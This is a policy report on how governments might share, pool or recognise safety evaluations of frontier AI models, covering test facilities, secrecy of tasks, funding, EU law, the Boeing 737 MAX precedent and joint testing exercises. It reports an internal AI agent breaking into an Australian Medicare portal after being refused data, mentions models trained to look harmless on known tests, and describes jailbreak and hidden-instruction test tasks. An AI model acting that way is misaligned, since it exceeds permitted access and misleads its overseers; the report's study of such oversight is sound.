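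The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights were public. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body, since access to the US market is the only incentive Hassabis gives. That may be enough for a company like Mistral AI, but it is a weak incentive for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and sells little in the US, because Americans could download the model anyway. The body could test such a model without permission, but only after release, when it would be too late to keep the model from spreading.

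Other governments would gain little from the plan as it stands. Hassabis hopes that the American effort will lead to shared international standards, but his plan gives foreign states no right to see the reports or request a test. Japan would be in much the same position as it is now with British results, except that companies would provide most of the tester's funding.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares related proposals from three chief executives. Amodei wants a US federal agency like the aviation regulator, with immediate power to block models, and Hassabis wants an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. The forum would make AI available to nations and companies "that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led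 international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman's proposal is the closest to a shared body because government representatives would take part, although the US would lead it.

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 and described the administration's reaction as very positive. By September the plan had changed. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, Stan relayed a report by The Information, which she had not verified, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

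The companies reportedly hope to launch this Standards Authority by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. That sounds more like an accreditation body than a laboratory. A foreign government would have less reason to trust it than the body Hassabis described, because no public authority would supervise it.

### What came before the United Nations

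In 2026 states had two obvious opportunities to propose a testing body at the UN. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, brought together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In its statement, the EU asked for the discussions to rest on a credible, independent scientific baseline (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). A scientific panel could provide this by reviewing other people's tests, without testing any models itself. The second opportunity came on 23 September, when Altman addressed the Security Council and, according to Stan, called for national and international standards for frontier AI.

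No formal proposal for a shared testing body is known to have come before either meeting. The closest thing is a joint statement that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published the day before Altman spoke. They want mandatory pre-release tests by qualified outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want countries in every region to be able to get evaluations they can trust, and ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

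Verifying compliance could mean running tests or checking that somebody else had run them, so the statement leaves room for a pooled facility but does not propose one. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not. France convened and signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, so it may find common methods easier to support than a new institution.

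### An agency, a club or one national tester

A shared tester could be a multilateral agency open to all states, a club of allies, or a national institute whose results other countries use. The table compares what each could offer. The entries on funding and incentives are partly guesses, because both would depend largely on the agreement.

| | Multilateral agency | Club of allied states | One national body |
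|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All member states | A few governments that already share secrets | The host government or a board at home |
| Who pays | Members, by an agreed scale | Members, perhaps with fees from developers | The host's taxpayers or its industry |
| Why developers would take part | Access to most of the world's markets | Access to the members' markets and expert advice | Access to the host's market |
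| Classified tests | Very difficult | Possible for some members | Possible |
| Time to set up | Probably many years | Perhaps a few years | Months, if the institute exists |
| Acceptance by outsiders | Highest | Low among rivals | Depends on the host's reputation |

An agency would suit the countries that now have no say. China also prefers this design, and in the summer of 2026 it called for a global AI organisation open to every country. But an agency that included both the US and China would struggle to agree on cyber tests, since each would be helping the other learn what an attacker can do. Belfield expects that his institutions could take years or decades to build. Altman seems aware of the problem. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said at a summit in February that the world may need "something like an IAEA", and that it had to be able to respond rapidly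 to change.

A club of democratic countries could start sooner than a body that included their rivals. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that AI executives and heads of government discussed a standards forum at the G7 summit in June, and that OpenAI's Lehane said afterwards it would let "the different democratic countries" work together. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the companies' offer if governments and civil society help to write the standards and the results are enforceable. However, rivals would dismiss the club's findings about their own models, so it would lose the main advantage of a pooled facility.

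The UK offered itself as the national tester in 2023, when the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* presented its new institute as a "global hub" for testing. The participating governments hoped to share the outcomes of evaluations with other countries "where relevant" (UK government, 2023). Countries that use such a hub depend on what its host considers relevant, and the host can also make decisions they don't expect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide releases in the summer of 2026 under pressure from Washington, which apparently caught other countries unprepared.

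A club that outsiders could observe looks like the most practical of these designs for testing cyber and biological risks. Members could later open the less sensitive work to every state.

### Getting a model to the testers

Suppose ten allied states own a facility in Switzerland, and OpenAI submits a new model 30 days before release. The facility needs both a version without safeguards and the version OpenAI plans to sell, so that it can test the safeguards separately.

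OpenAI could deliver the weights in encrypted form. The testers would load them onto computers with no internet connection and delete them after the test. They would then control the whole experiment, and OpenAI wouldn't see the tasks. But thieves who got into the building or recruited an employee could take a model that helps with attacks and refuses nothing.

OpenAI could instead keep the weights in its own data centre and let the testers send tasks over a private line. There would be no weights to steal in Switzerland, but OpenAI might be able to read the tasks, and the testers couldn't easily confirm which model was answering.

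A third option is a sealed set of computers inside OpenAI's data centre. Special hardware would keep the company from reading the tasks and the testers from copying the weights. Engineers already use this approach, called confidential computing, for other sensitive data, but it may not withstand an intelligence service with physical access to the machines.

Whichever route they chose, OpenAI would also supply a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later use it to check that the model on sale was the one described in the report.

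Theft is the most serious objection to delivering models to the facility. Over a year, it might receive the most capable models of every major developer, which would make it a very attractive target. The fair comparison is with several institutes that each hold a copy. A single site would be safer than five institutes unless thieves were about five times as likely to succeed there as at any one of the five. But a break-in could expose several developers' models at once, so the facility should delete each model before the next arrives when the schedule allows.

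RAND describes five levels of security for model weights. At the third level, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but according to Belfield, no company had reached that level in 2024. A highly secure site in Switzerland would do little to protect the weights if the developer's own copy were easier to steal. OpenAI might also need the US government's permission to send its weights abroad. If so, remote access would be the only realistic option.

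### Keeping the tasks secret

A developer that knew the test tasks could train its next model to do well on them, or to appear harmless. Hassabis wants his standards body to develop held-out tests, which developers never see, and to update its tests perhaps every quarter. A shared facility would need this protection more, because one leak would spoil the evidence that all ten members relied on.

The facility could publish the aims of a test, the tools and budget it gives to the model, and the scoring method. Only the staff who build and run the test would see the tasks. OpenAI's engineers could use practice tasks of the same type to check that the model was working properly. After retiring a task set, the facility could publish it so outsiders could judge its quality. The Paris Call's planned repository might be a good place to publish it.

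Classified tasks are harder for a shared facility to handle. The US might know of a weakness in power stations that it would never show to engineers from nine other countries. It could send a sealed test that only Americans may run and report just the score, but the other members would then have to trust another state's result, which the facility was meant to make unnecessary. The members could limit the problem by publishing which results came from sealed tests and deciding for themselves how much weight to give them.

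### Fitting the work into 30 days

Loading the model and checking the set-up might take three days. The testers would then begin the automated questions and the long agent tests. Twelve runs of Zero Energy, one after another, would take three weeks at GPT-6 Astra's usual pace, so the facility would have to run several copies of the model at once. It would also have to reserve about the last ten days for reading logs, writing the report and dealing with objections.

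Some questions take more than a month to answer. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests asking what evidence would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with a model's help. Even a harmless version of this trial would probably take months. The facility could run it on an older model, then use the quick tests to estimate how much more dangerous the new one is.

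Critics can reasonably worry that an international body would be slow, especially if several developers finish models in the same month. How long they would wait depends on how many models the facility can test at once. Assume that eight developers submit six models each a year and that a test takes 30 days on average. A standard queueing formula, which treats arrivals as random and the length of tests as highly variable, gives these average waits:

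| Models the facility can test at once | Average wait before a test starts |
|---|---|
| 4 | More than a year |
| 5 | 15 days |
| 6 | 4 days |
| 7 | 1 day |

On average, just under four tests would be running at any time, so four teams could barely keep up and any rush would leave a long backlog. Two or three extra teams would nearly remove the wait. The numbers of developers and models are invented, and tests of a fixed length would produce shorter queues, but the facility shouldn't aim to keep every team busy all the time. Finance ministries may find idle teams hard to accept. The members could also agree that a developer may release its model if the facility misses the deadline. OpenAI has proposed this rule for the American centre, but it would reward any developer that caused delays.

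### Who signs, and who can object

The head of the evaluation and reviewers from at least two states that don't host the developer should sign the report, and any of them should be able to add a dissent. The report would describe what the model did, under what conditions, and how uncertain the results are. The signers would vouch for the evidence, not for the model's safety, and each member state would decide how to respond.

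All ten governments would get the full report, apart from details of sealed tests. OpenAI would see it a few days earlier so that it could point out mistakes, such as a misconfigured router. If OpenAI and the facility still disagreed, a panel that had no part in the test would decide the technical question. The facility should be able to warn members about an urgent danger before the panel decides.

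Member states need a right of appeal too. A developer will appeal a finding that its model is dangerous but has no reason to appeal one that is too reassuring. If only developers could appeal, corrections would tend to go in their favour. Any two members might therefore be allowed to demand more attempts, a larger budget or different tools.

### Who pays for the facility

Whoever pays for most of the facility could influence it without giving orders. Staff might avoid a test that would embarrass the main funder, especially shortly before a budget vote. If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others have to raise their payments by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep the budget the same. Their payments would rise by a third if the departing member had paid 25%, and double if it had paid 50%.

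The members could cap each state's share of the funding, commit money for five years at a time and keep a reserve large enough to replace the largest contribution for a year or two. They could also allocate votes independently of contributions. The US might refuse to join on those terms, since testing its companies' models would be most of the work. A facility without the US could still test models that developers chose to send, but it would have little power to require them to send any.

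Industry funding causes similar problems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can easily afford the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification system requires, and Axios reports fears that new rules would entrench them. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. A compulsory fee on developers that governments collect and the facility spends would reduce this problem, because developers couldn't withhold the money after a bad result.

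### When the shared test is wrong

If every country closed its own institute and relied on Switzerland, a mistake there would mislead all of them, and there might be nobody left with the skill to notice it. Separate institutes can also repeat each other's errors, but they have a chance of catching them.

The IAEA has its own laboratory near Vienna but also sends samples from nuclear sites to laboratories in several member states, so an important result doesn't have to depend on one set of instruments. A pooled facility could likewise have two teams build and score some tests separately, and it could pay national institutes to repeat a random selection of tests. Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which might uncover more problems, although competitors have an interest in finding them.

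These checks would use up part of the saving. Members might still be able to afford them by focusing on the results that matter most, such as a surprisingly low score from a model that did well on every other test. Each member should also keep a small staff at home that can understand the reports and run its own test, because otherwise it would have to trust the facility's results without being able to check them.

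## The case for each state keeping its own judgement

Even the members of a pooled facility would need some staff at home to check its results, and many legislators would want their government to keep much more control than that. Suppose a treaty obliged the UK to accept Canadian evaluations, British hospitals started using a model that Canada had tested, and the model then broke into patient records. MPs would ask the health secretary why the UK had allowed it, and they would probably be angrier to hear, truthfully, that the treaty had left no choice.

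Critics have three reasons for keeping evaluation under national control. A government answers to its own voters and courts, who can't question a foreign institute. States may lawfully want protection from different things. And a duty to accept results could stop a government from acting when it learns something new. The legislators and scholars who come closest to making these arguments were mostly writing about AI regulation or trade in general, not about a treaty on frontier evaluations.

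### Voters and courts

In November 2026 British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". They also listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

The MPs were mainly worried about companies. The Society for Computers & Law reports in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* that they had heard developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. But the same reasoning applies to foreign governments. British voters can't remove the head of the Japanese institute as they can a minister, and a Commons committee can't compel a Japanese official to give evidence. Even The Future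 Society, which proposed mutual recognition, writes in *Safer together* that each country must address its own AI risks. It also wants civil society groups in the Network as a critical voice for accountability.

A harder problem is defending a decision in court when it relies on another state's evaluation, especially in the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or change it. If the fine depended on a UK AISI test result, the judges would want to know how the test worked and might ask for the logs. The Commission could hand over its own records, but it couldn't order UK AISI to hand over the logs.

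EU judges have also limited how much power an authority may give away. In *Meroni* (1958), the court ruled that the authority in charge of coal and steel could not hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies, only clearly defined tasks whose performance it could supervise. Lawyers would have to work out how far this applies to a foreign institute under an international agreement. On the face of it, promising to accept the number of successful attacks in a test looks much safer than promising to follow the British decision about what to do next.

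The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis describes mutual recognition in trade as an agreement to transfer regulatory authority from the country that receives a product to the country it comes from. Accepting another state's evaluations of frontier AI models could instead transfer that authority to a third country. If Japan accepted British tests of an American model, the authority would go to Britain, even though the model was not developed there and Britain has no duty to protect Japanese users.

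Supporters can answer that a minister is still responsible for the decision to rely on foreign evidence. Parliament could debate the agreement before joining, review it every few years and eventually leave. This is a fair answer for the agreement as a whole, but it doesn't help much with a single bad test, because leaving over one result would be disproportionate.

### Different risks, languages and computers

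According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could oversee models in different ways, supported closer exchanges between countries on risk assessment, and pointed to the expertise of Japan's institute. She seems to have wanted states to share more evidence without adopting a single system of oversight.

Two countries can use the same score even if they tolerate different levels of risk. If a model succeeds at a particular attack on power stations in 5% of attempts, a country whose grid depends on a few old control systems might reasonably refuse the model, while one with newer equipment and plenty of spare capacity might allow it.

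Accepting another country's evaluation is harder when a country needs a different test. Researchers at Brown University found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English. When they tried each request in several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, it gave harmful help 79% of the time. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models may have closed much of this gap, but a South African regulator would still have good reason to ask for a test in Zulu before relying on a British finding that a model's safeguards hold. *Safer together* mentions that Singapore has already worked with Anthropic on attacking models in different languages and cultural contexts.

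Countries' computer systems also differ. Japan may learn from tests on a cyber range in London how well a model attacks Windows networks, but it would learn much less about how well the model attacks the software in a Japanese hospital. These differences are a reason to add local tests to the foreign ones, but a weaker reason to repeat the whole evaluation, because a model that can find an unknown weakness in one network can probably find some in others.

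### When the evidence changes

A government may also learn about a danger after it has accepted a reassuring result. Suppose an institute tests a model in March and finds that it can't complete a serious cyberattack. In May, a programmer publishes software that lets the model work for days without losing track of its plan, and the model starts to succeed. If a treaty obliged every member to treat the March result as its own finding, a regulator that wanted to restrict the model might first have to ask the institute to correct that result. The institute could be busy, or reluctant to admit that its test had been too easy.

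The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks regulation needs to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology. According to the Society for Computers & Law, it wants a new British regulator with powers to pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. A strict duty to accept foreign results could conflict with these powers, because a developer would argue that the accepted result left the regulator no grounds to intervene.

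This is the most serious of the three objections if the duty has no exceptions, though it is also the easiest to address in the text of an agreement.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia has had to consider these issues after an incident in the early hours of 19 June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

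OpenAI later said that the agent had found a way to give the server instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, described the incident as low impact and without regulatory implications.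 The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of it only the next day.

Australian politicians got much of this information by asking for it. Gallagher released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in October, repeated the company's apology and said it would support mandatory incident reporting. Payman had no comparable way to get emails from the British or American institute. The episode is therefore good evidence for the accountability argument, even though it began with a company rather than a foreign government.

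The inquiry's committee, which included members of both main parties, sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

On 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, the government announced that it would make safety and security measures compulsory for frontier developers operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties. Companies would have to:

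- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, and companies that broke them would face significant penalties. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider criminal law reforms, such as an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, Information Age reported. Albanese conceded that the direct effects of the breach had been minor but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. His defence minister, Richard Marles, called for independent assessment of AI models,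 according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

The Medicare breach is limited evidence about foreign evaluations, because none of the published accounts suggest that Australia had relied on another country's test of this agent. A test before release might also not have covered an internal agent without safeguards. Faster reporting would have helped Australia more directly, and experts working inside OpenAI might have noticed the breach before August. Still, a government that found out so late would understandably want its own regulator.

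### Whether Australia would count foreign tests

The Australian government hasn't settled whether models should be tested at home. Officials said in November that the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, Information Age reported, which suggests domestic testing. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee's final report calls for evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. But it leans away from domestic testing for companies that train their models abroad, suggesting that they be allowed to comply through the international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies.

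Leading developers mostly train their models outside Australia, so this route could become the normal one for them. Under it, Australia might accept a British report on an OpenAI model as proof of compliance, which would be close to reciprocal acceptance, although Britain would have promised nothing in return. Australia might instead ask the UK institute to place an evaluator inside OpenAI on its behalf, or send its own staff and use the Network only to arrange access. The British and American institutes both depend on developers' consent, so the first two options would work only if the developer agreed or Australia made the developer's cooperation a condition of doing business there.

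The committee's recommendations are not government policy. The announcement of 10 November did not specify what independent evaluation will involve, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Australia signed a pact with the UK on AI security in May 2026, but *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), from the British science and technology department (DSIT), describes the UK institute's role abroad as sharing best practice. If Australia wants British tests to count, it will probably have to write that into the new law.

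### What EU law lets the Commission do

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to run its own tests when a developer's compliance is in doubt or a serious risk at EU level needs investigating. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt a risk investigation. Before testing, the Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented.

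The Commission can demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. If the evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work, including members of the scientific panel. The experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. These criteria don't expressly exclude a British expert, but they might exclude an organisation that works inside OpenAI under contract, depending on how strictly the Commission reads "independent". A foreign evaluator could therefore work for the Commission, but the Commission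 would choose the evaluator and remain responsible for the result.

The Act also shows that EU legislators can write a recognition clause when they want one. For high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, Article 39 lets assessment bodies from a non-EU country do the work of European ones if that country has an agreement with the EU. The Act has no matching clause for evaluations of general-purpose models. The AI Office can read a British report and decide that it doesn't need to run its own test, but the Act does not oblige it to treat the report as equivalent.

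### Accepting the evidence but keeping the decision

Most of these objections are much weaker if states accept each other's evidence but still make their own decisions. The British committee already wants to separate these jobs within the UK, with ministers deciding which risks are acceptable, UK AISI supplying technical evidence, and a new regulator enforcing the rules. Evidence from Japan could enter that system at the same point as UK AISI's, and MPs could still question the minister who used it.

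Acceptance would then mean that a state starts from the foreign result and must give reasons for departing from it. The EU does something similar for many ordinary goods. A member state that wants to keep out a product lawfully sold in another must normally explain why in writing and give its evidence. Publishing the reasons would also help voters see whether their government had rejected a result because of a real danger or to protect a local company.

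A safeguard clause would let a state suspend acceptance at once if new evidence emerged. Suppose Japan had accepted a British cyber evaluation and then learned that the developer had given the model new tools. If Japan suspended acceptance, it would tell the UK and the developer why, publish whatever it safely could, and either run its own test or ask the UK to repeat the evaluation. The suspension would end after a fixed time, say 60 days, unless Japan could show that the danger remained. If the two governments disagreed about the technical facts, a panel from other members could settle them.

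Other agreements contain similar terms. World Trade Organization rules let a state provisionally restrict food imports when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that it seeks more evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time. The AI Act lets a national authority restrict an AI system that presents a risk and notify the other member states afterwards. They have three months to object, and if any does, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. The US and the EU accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each assessed the other's inspectors first, and either can suspend its acceptance.

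A government can't invoke a safeguard clause over a problem it hasn't heard about. If Australia had been party to such an agreement in the summer of 2026, it couldn't have invoked the clause over the Medicare breach until September. States would therefore also have to report incidents, mistakes in their tests and changes to a model as soon as they learned of them, and require developers to do the same.

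Finally, each state could retest a random sample of the results it accepts. If a partner makes a serious mistake in a share *e* of its evaluations, and a retest always reveals it, the chance that *n* retests find at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ:

| Share of evaluations with a serious mistake | 5 retests | 10 retests | 20 retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
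| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Ten retests would probably expose a careless institute, but they could easily miss a good one's occasional errors. Doing that many also takes time when few new frontier models come out each year. States should therefore choose some retests deliberately, for example when a mistake could not be undone.

Random retests can preserve most of the savings. In the earlier example with five governments, 70% overlap and 20 staff-weeks per test, acceptance saved the developer 52 staff-weeks. If governments repeated the accepted part of one test in five, the developer would still save about 41 staff-weeks on average.

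A government that must publish its reasons and meet a deadline will probably use these exceptions less often than one that can ignore foreign results without doing either. Critics may still object that a promise with this many exceptions is worth little. They are partly right, because a government that suspends every result or retests every model has not accepted anything. Developers would still face different decisions in different countries, but they would at least be arguing about the same evidence.

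### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on one another's approvals for decades, and this arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. When an American company develops a new airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the approval, and other regulators build on its work. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validated that approval, relying on the FAA for much of the detail.

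The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. When the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA then brought together experts from NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the certification. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked to assess it independently. Different groups had received only fragments of information about it, and Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA had therefore relied partly on Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft.

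After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did so on 12 March. Neither waited for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which still considered the aircraft safe to fly and grounded it only on 13 March. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and carry out a broader review of the aircraft. EASA and Canada each did their own flight tests.

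The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. Canada and EASA followed in January 2021 but disagreed with the FAA on one point. Both allowed pilots to switch off the warning that shakes the control column when it activates by mistake, because the shaking could distract them in an emergency. The FAA didn't adopt that procedure. The regulators had largely the same evidence and came to slightly different conclusions about how pilots would behave.

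The 737 MAX crashes are a strong argument against accepting a foreign approval without question, but they don't show that every regulator should have repeated the whole certification. EASA had the right to make its own judgement in 2017 and still missed the danger. Another regulator that received the same incomplete information from Boeing might have missed it too. After the crashes, EASA had a specific problem to investigate, engineers who could do so, and the legal power to keep the aircraft grounded. A state would need equivalents of all three to use a safeguard clause for frontier models effectively.

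AI regulators may also have less time to act than aviation regulators. EASA could ground an airliner within hours, and OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, people download copies that no government can recall. Suspending such a model later would be almost useless, so any participating state should be able to raise a specific doubt before release and get a second test.

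### Judgement without staff

A government benefits less from the right to decide if it has nobody to examine the evidence. Canada has allocated about A$50 million over five years to its AI safety institute, and Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its own, according to *Red warning light*, by the Australian research centre ADM+S. By comparison, OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. These institutes can run some tests, but they couldn't check every model for every serious danger.

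Australia may soon have the legal powers without enough people to use them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wants the government to set clear capability requirements for people who test high-risk models. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society's members would presumably benefit from such requirements, but the question is sensible. Existing staff also need to hear about problems. Services Australia had not involved the AI Safety Institute in the Medicare incident when the minister's office asked on 19 September, even though the agency had been working on the incident for more than a week.

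States with little technical expertise can still use their discretion in a crude way. Many countries grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, before anybody had explained the second crash. They could make that decision without software engineers because two new aircraft had crashed within five months. But deciding when it was safe to fly again took experts, and smaller regulators generally waited for the FAA or EASA to finish their reviews.

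A small country that bans a frontier model also has less bargaining power than one that bans an airliner. Boeing wanted to sell aircraft almost everywhere, but losing a small market may hardly affect an AI developer. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee heard that suppliers' decisions and foreign export controls can affect the country's access to advanced models, even from close allies. The government hopes to gain more access and influence by persuading companies to train models in Australia.

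A state with no testers would give up little real freedom by accepting foreign results, and in return it could ask for full reports, prompt warnings and the right to request a retest. It would still need a few people who could read the reports and notice if nobody had tested the model in the country's languages or on the kinds of computers its hospitals use.

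## Whether different institutes get the same results for the same model

A government that relies on foreign reports has to know whether a score of 35% from Seoul means the same as 35% from Singapore. There is little direct evidence on this. Institutes have run several joint testing exercises since 2024, but in most of them one institute ran the model while the others translated tasks or graded answers. The best comparison is from June 2026, when Singapore and Korea published results from running the same tasks on the same models with software that each had built separately. Their results agreed closely on some measures and differed widely on others.

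### The Network's three exercises

In the Network's first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text. They found that small differences in method, and in how each institute optimised the model, could change the scores.

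The second exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates it to 10 February 2025 and says that Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. All of the Network's ten members except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. Human graders at the participating institutes and an LLM judge (a language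 model that scores another model's work) then assessed the answers.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The published figures come from a single run per language because Singapore had run the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and considered the results consistent enough. Chance therefore probably explains little of the gap, at least for Japanese.

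Translation may explain more of the differences in results. Some translated prompts kept their English names, so a model received a mix of two languages. Cultural norms also affected grading. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite, so a grader looking for a plain refusal could miss them. In other languages, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

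Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with slightly different set-ups for running the models. Only this part of the exercise compared institutes directly, and the report's executive summary gives no figure for how much their scores differed from Singapore's.

The third exercise tested agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the Network published the results on 17 July 2025, to accompany its meeting in Vancouver. The same nine members took part, again without the US. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on hacking.

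*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or on a website. Still others were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. An agent passed a task if it behaved safely. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged about 23%.

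Many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. Singapore ran each test once, and for a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. The larger model did better in English, but the smaller one did not. Faulty translation also caused some failures, for instance when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use.

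The scoring was less reliable than in the second exercise. One LLM judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, the judges considered a user's attempt to move money out of stolen accounts harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, although both were stricter in Mandarin. A government comparing one institute's human-graded results with another's machine-graded results could easily mistake this disagreement for a difference between models.

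In the hacking half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models on puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They used 79 puzzles from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each. After running the same baseline to make their set-ups consistent, each institute changed different settings. The published results therefore show the effects of those settings, but provide little evidence of how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had worked alone.

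The choice of puzzles had by far the largest effect. The better model solved about 68% of attempts on Intercode but only 11% on Cybench. Two institutes could report "cyber ability" scores more than 50 points apart for the same model because they had picked different puzzles.

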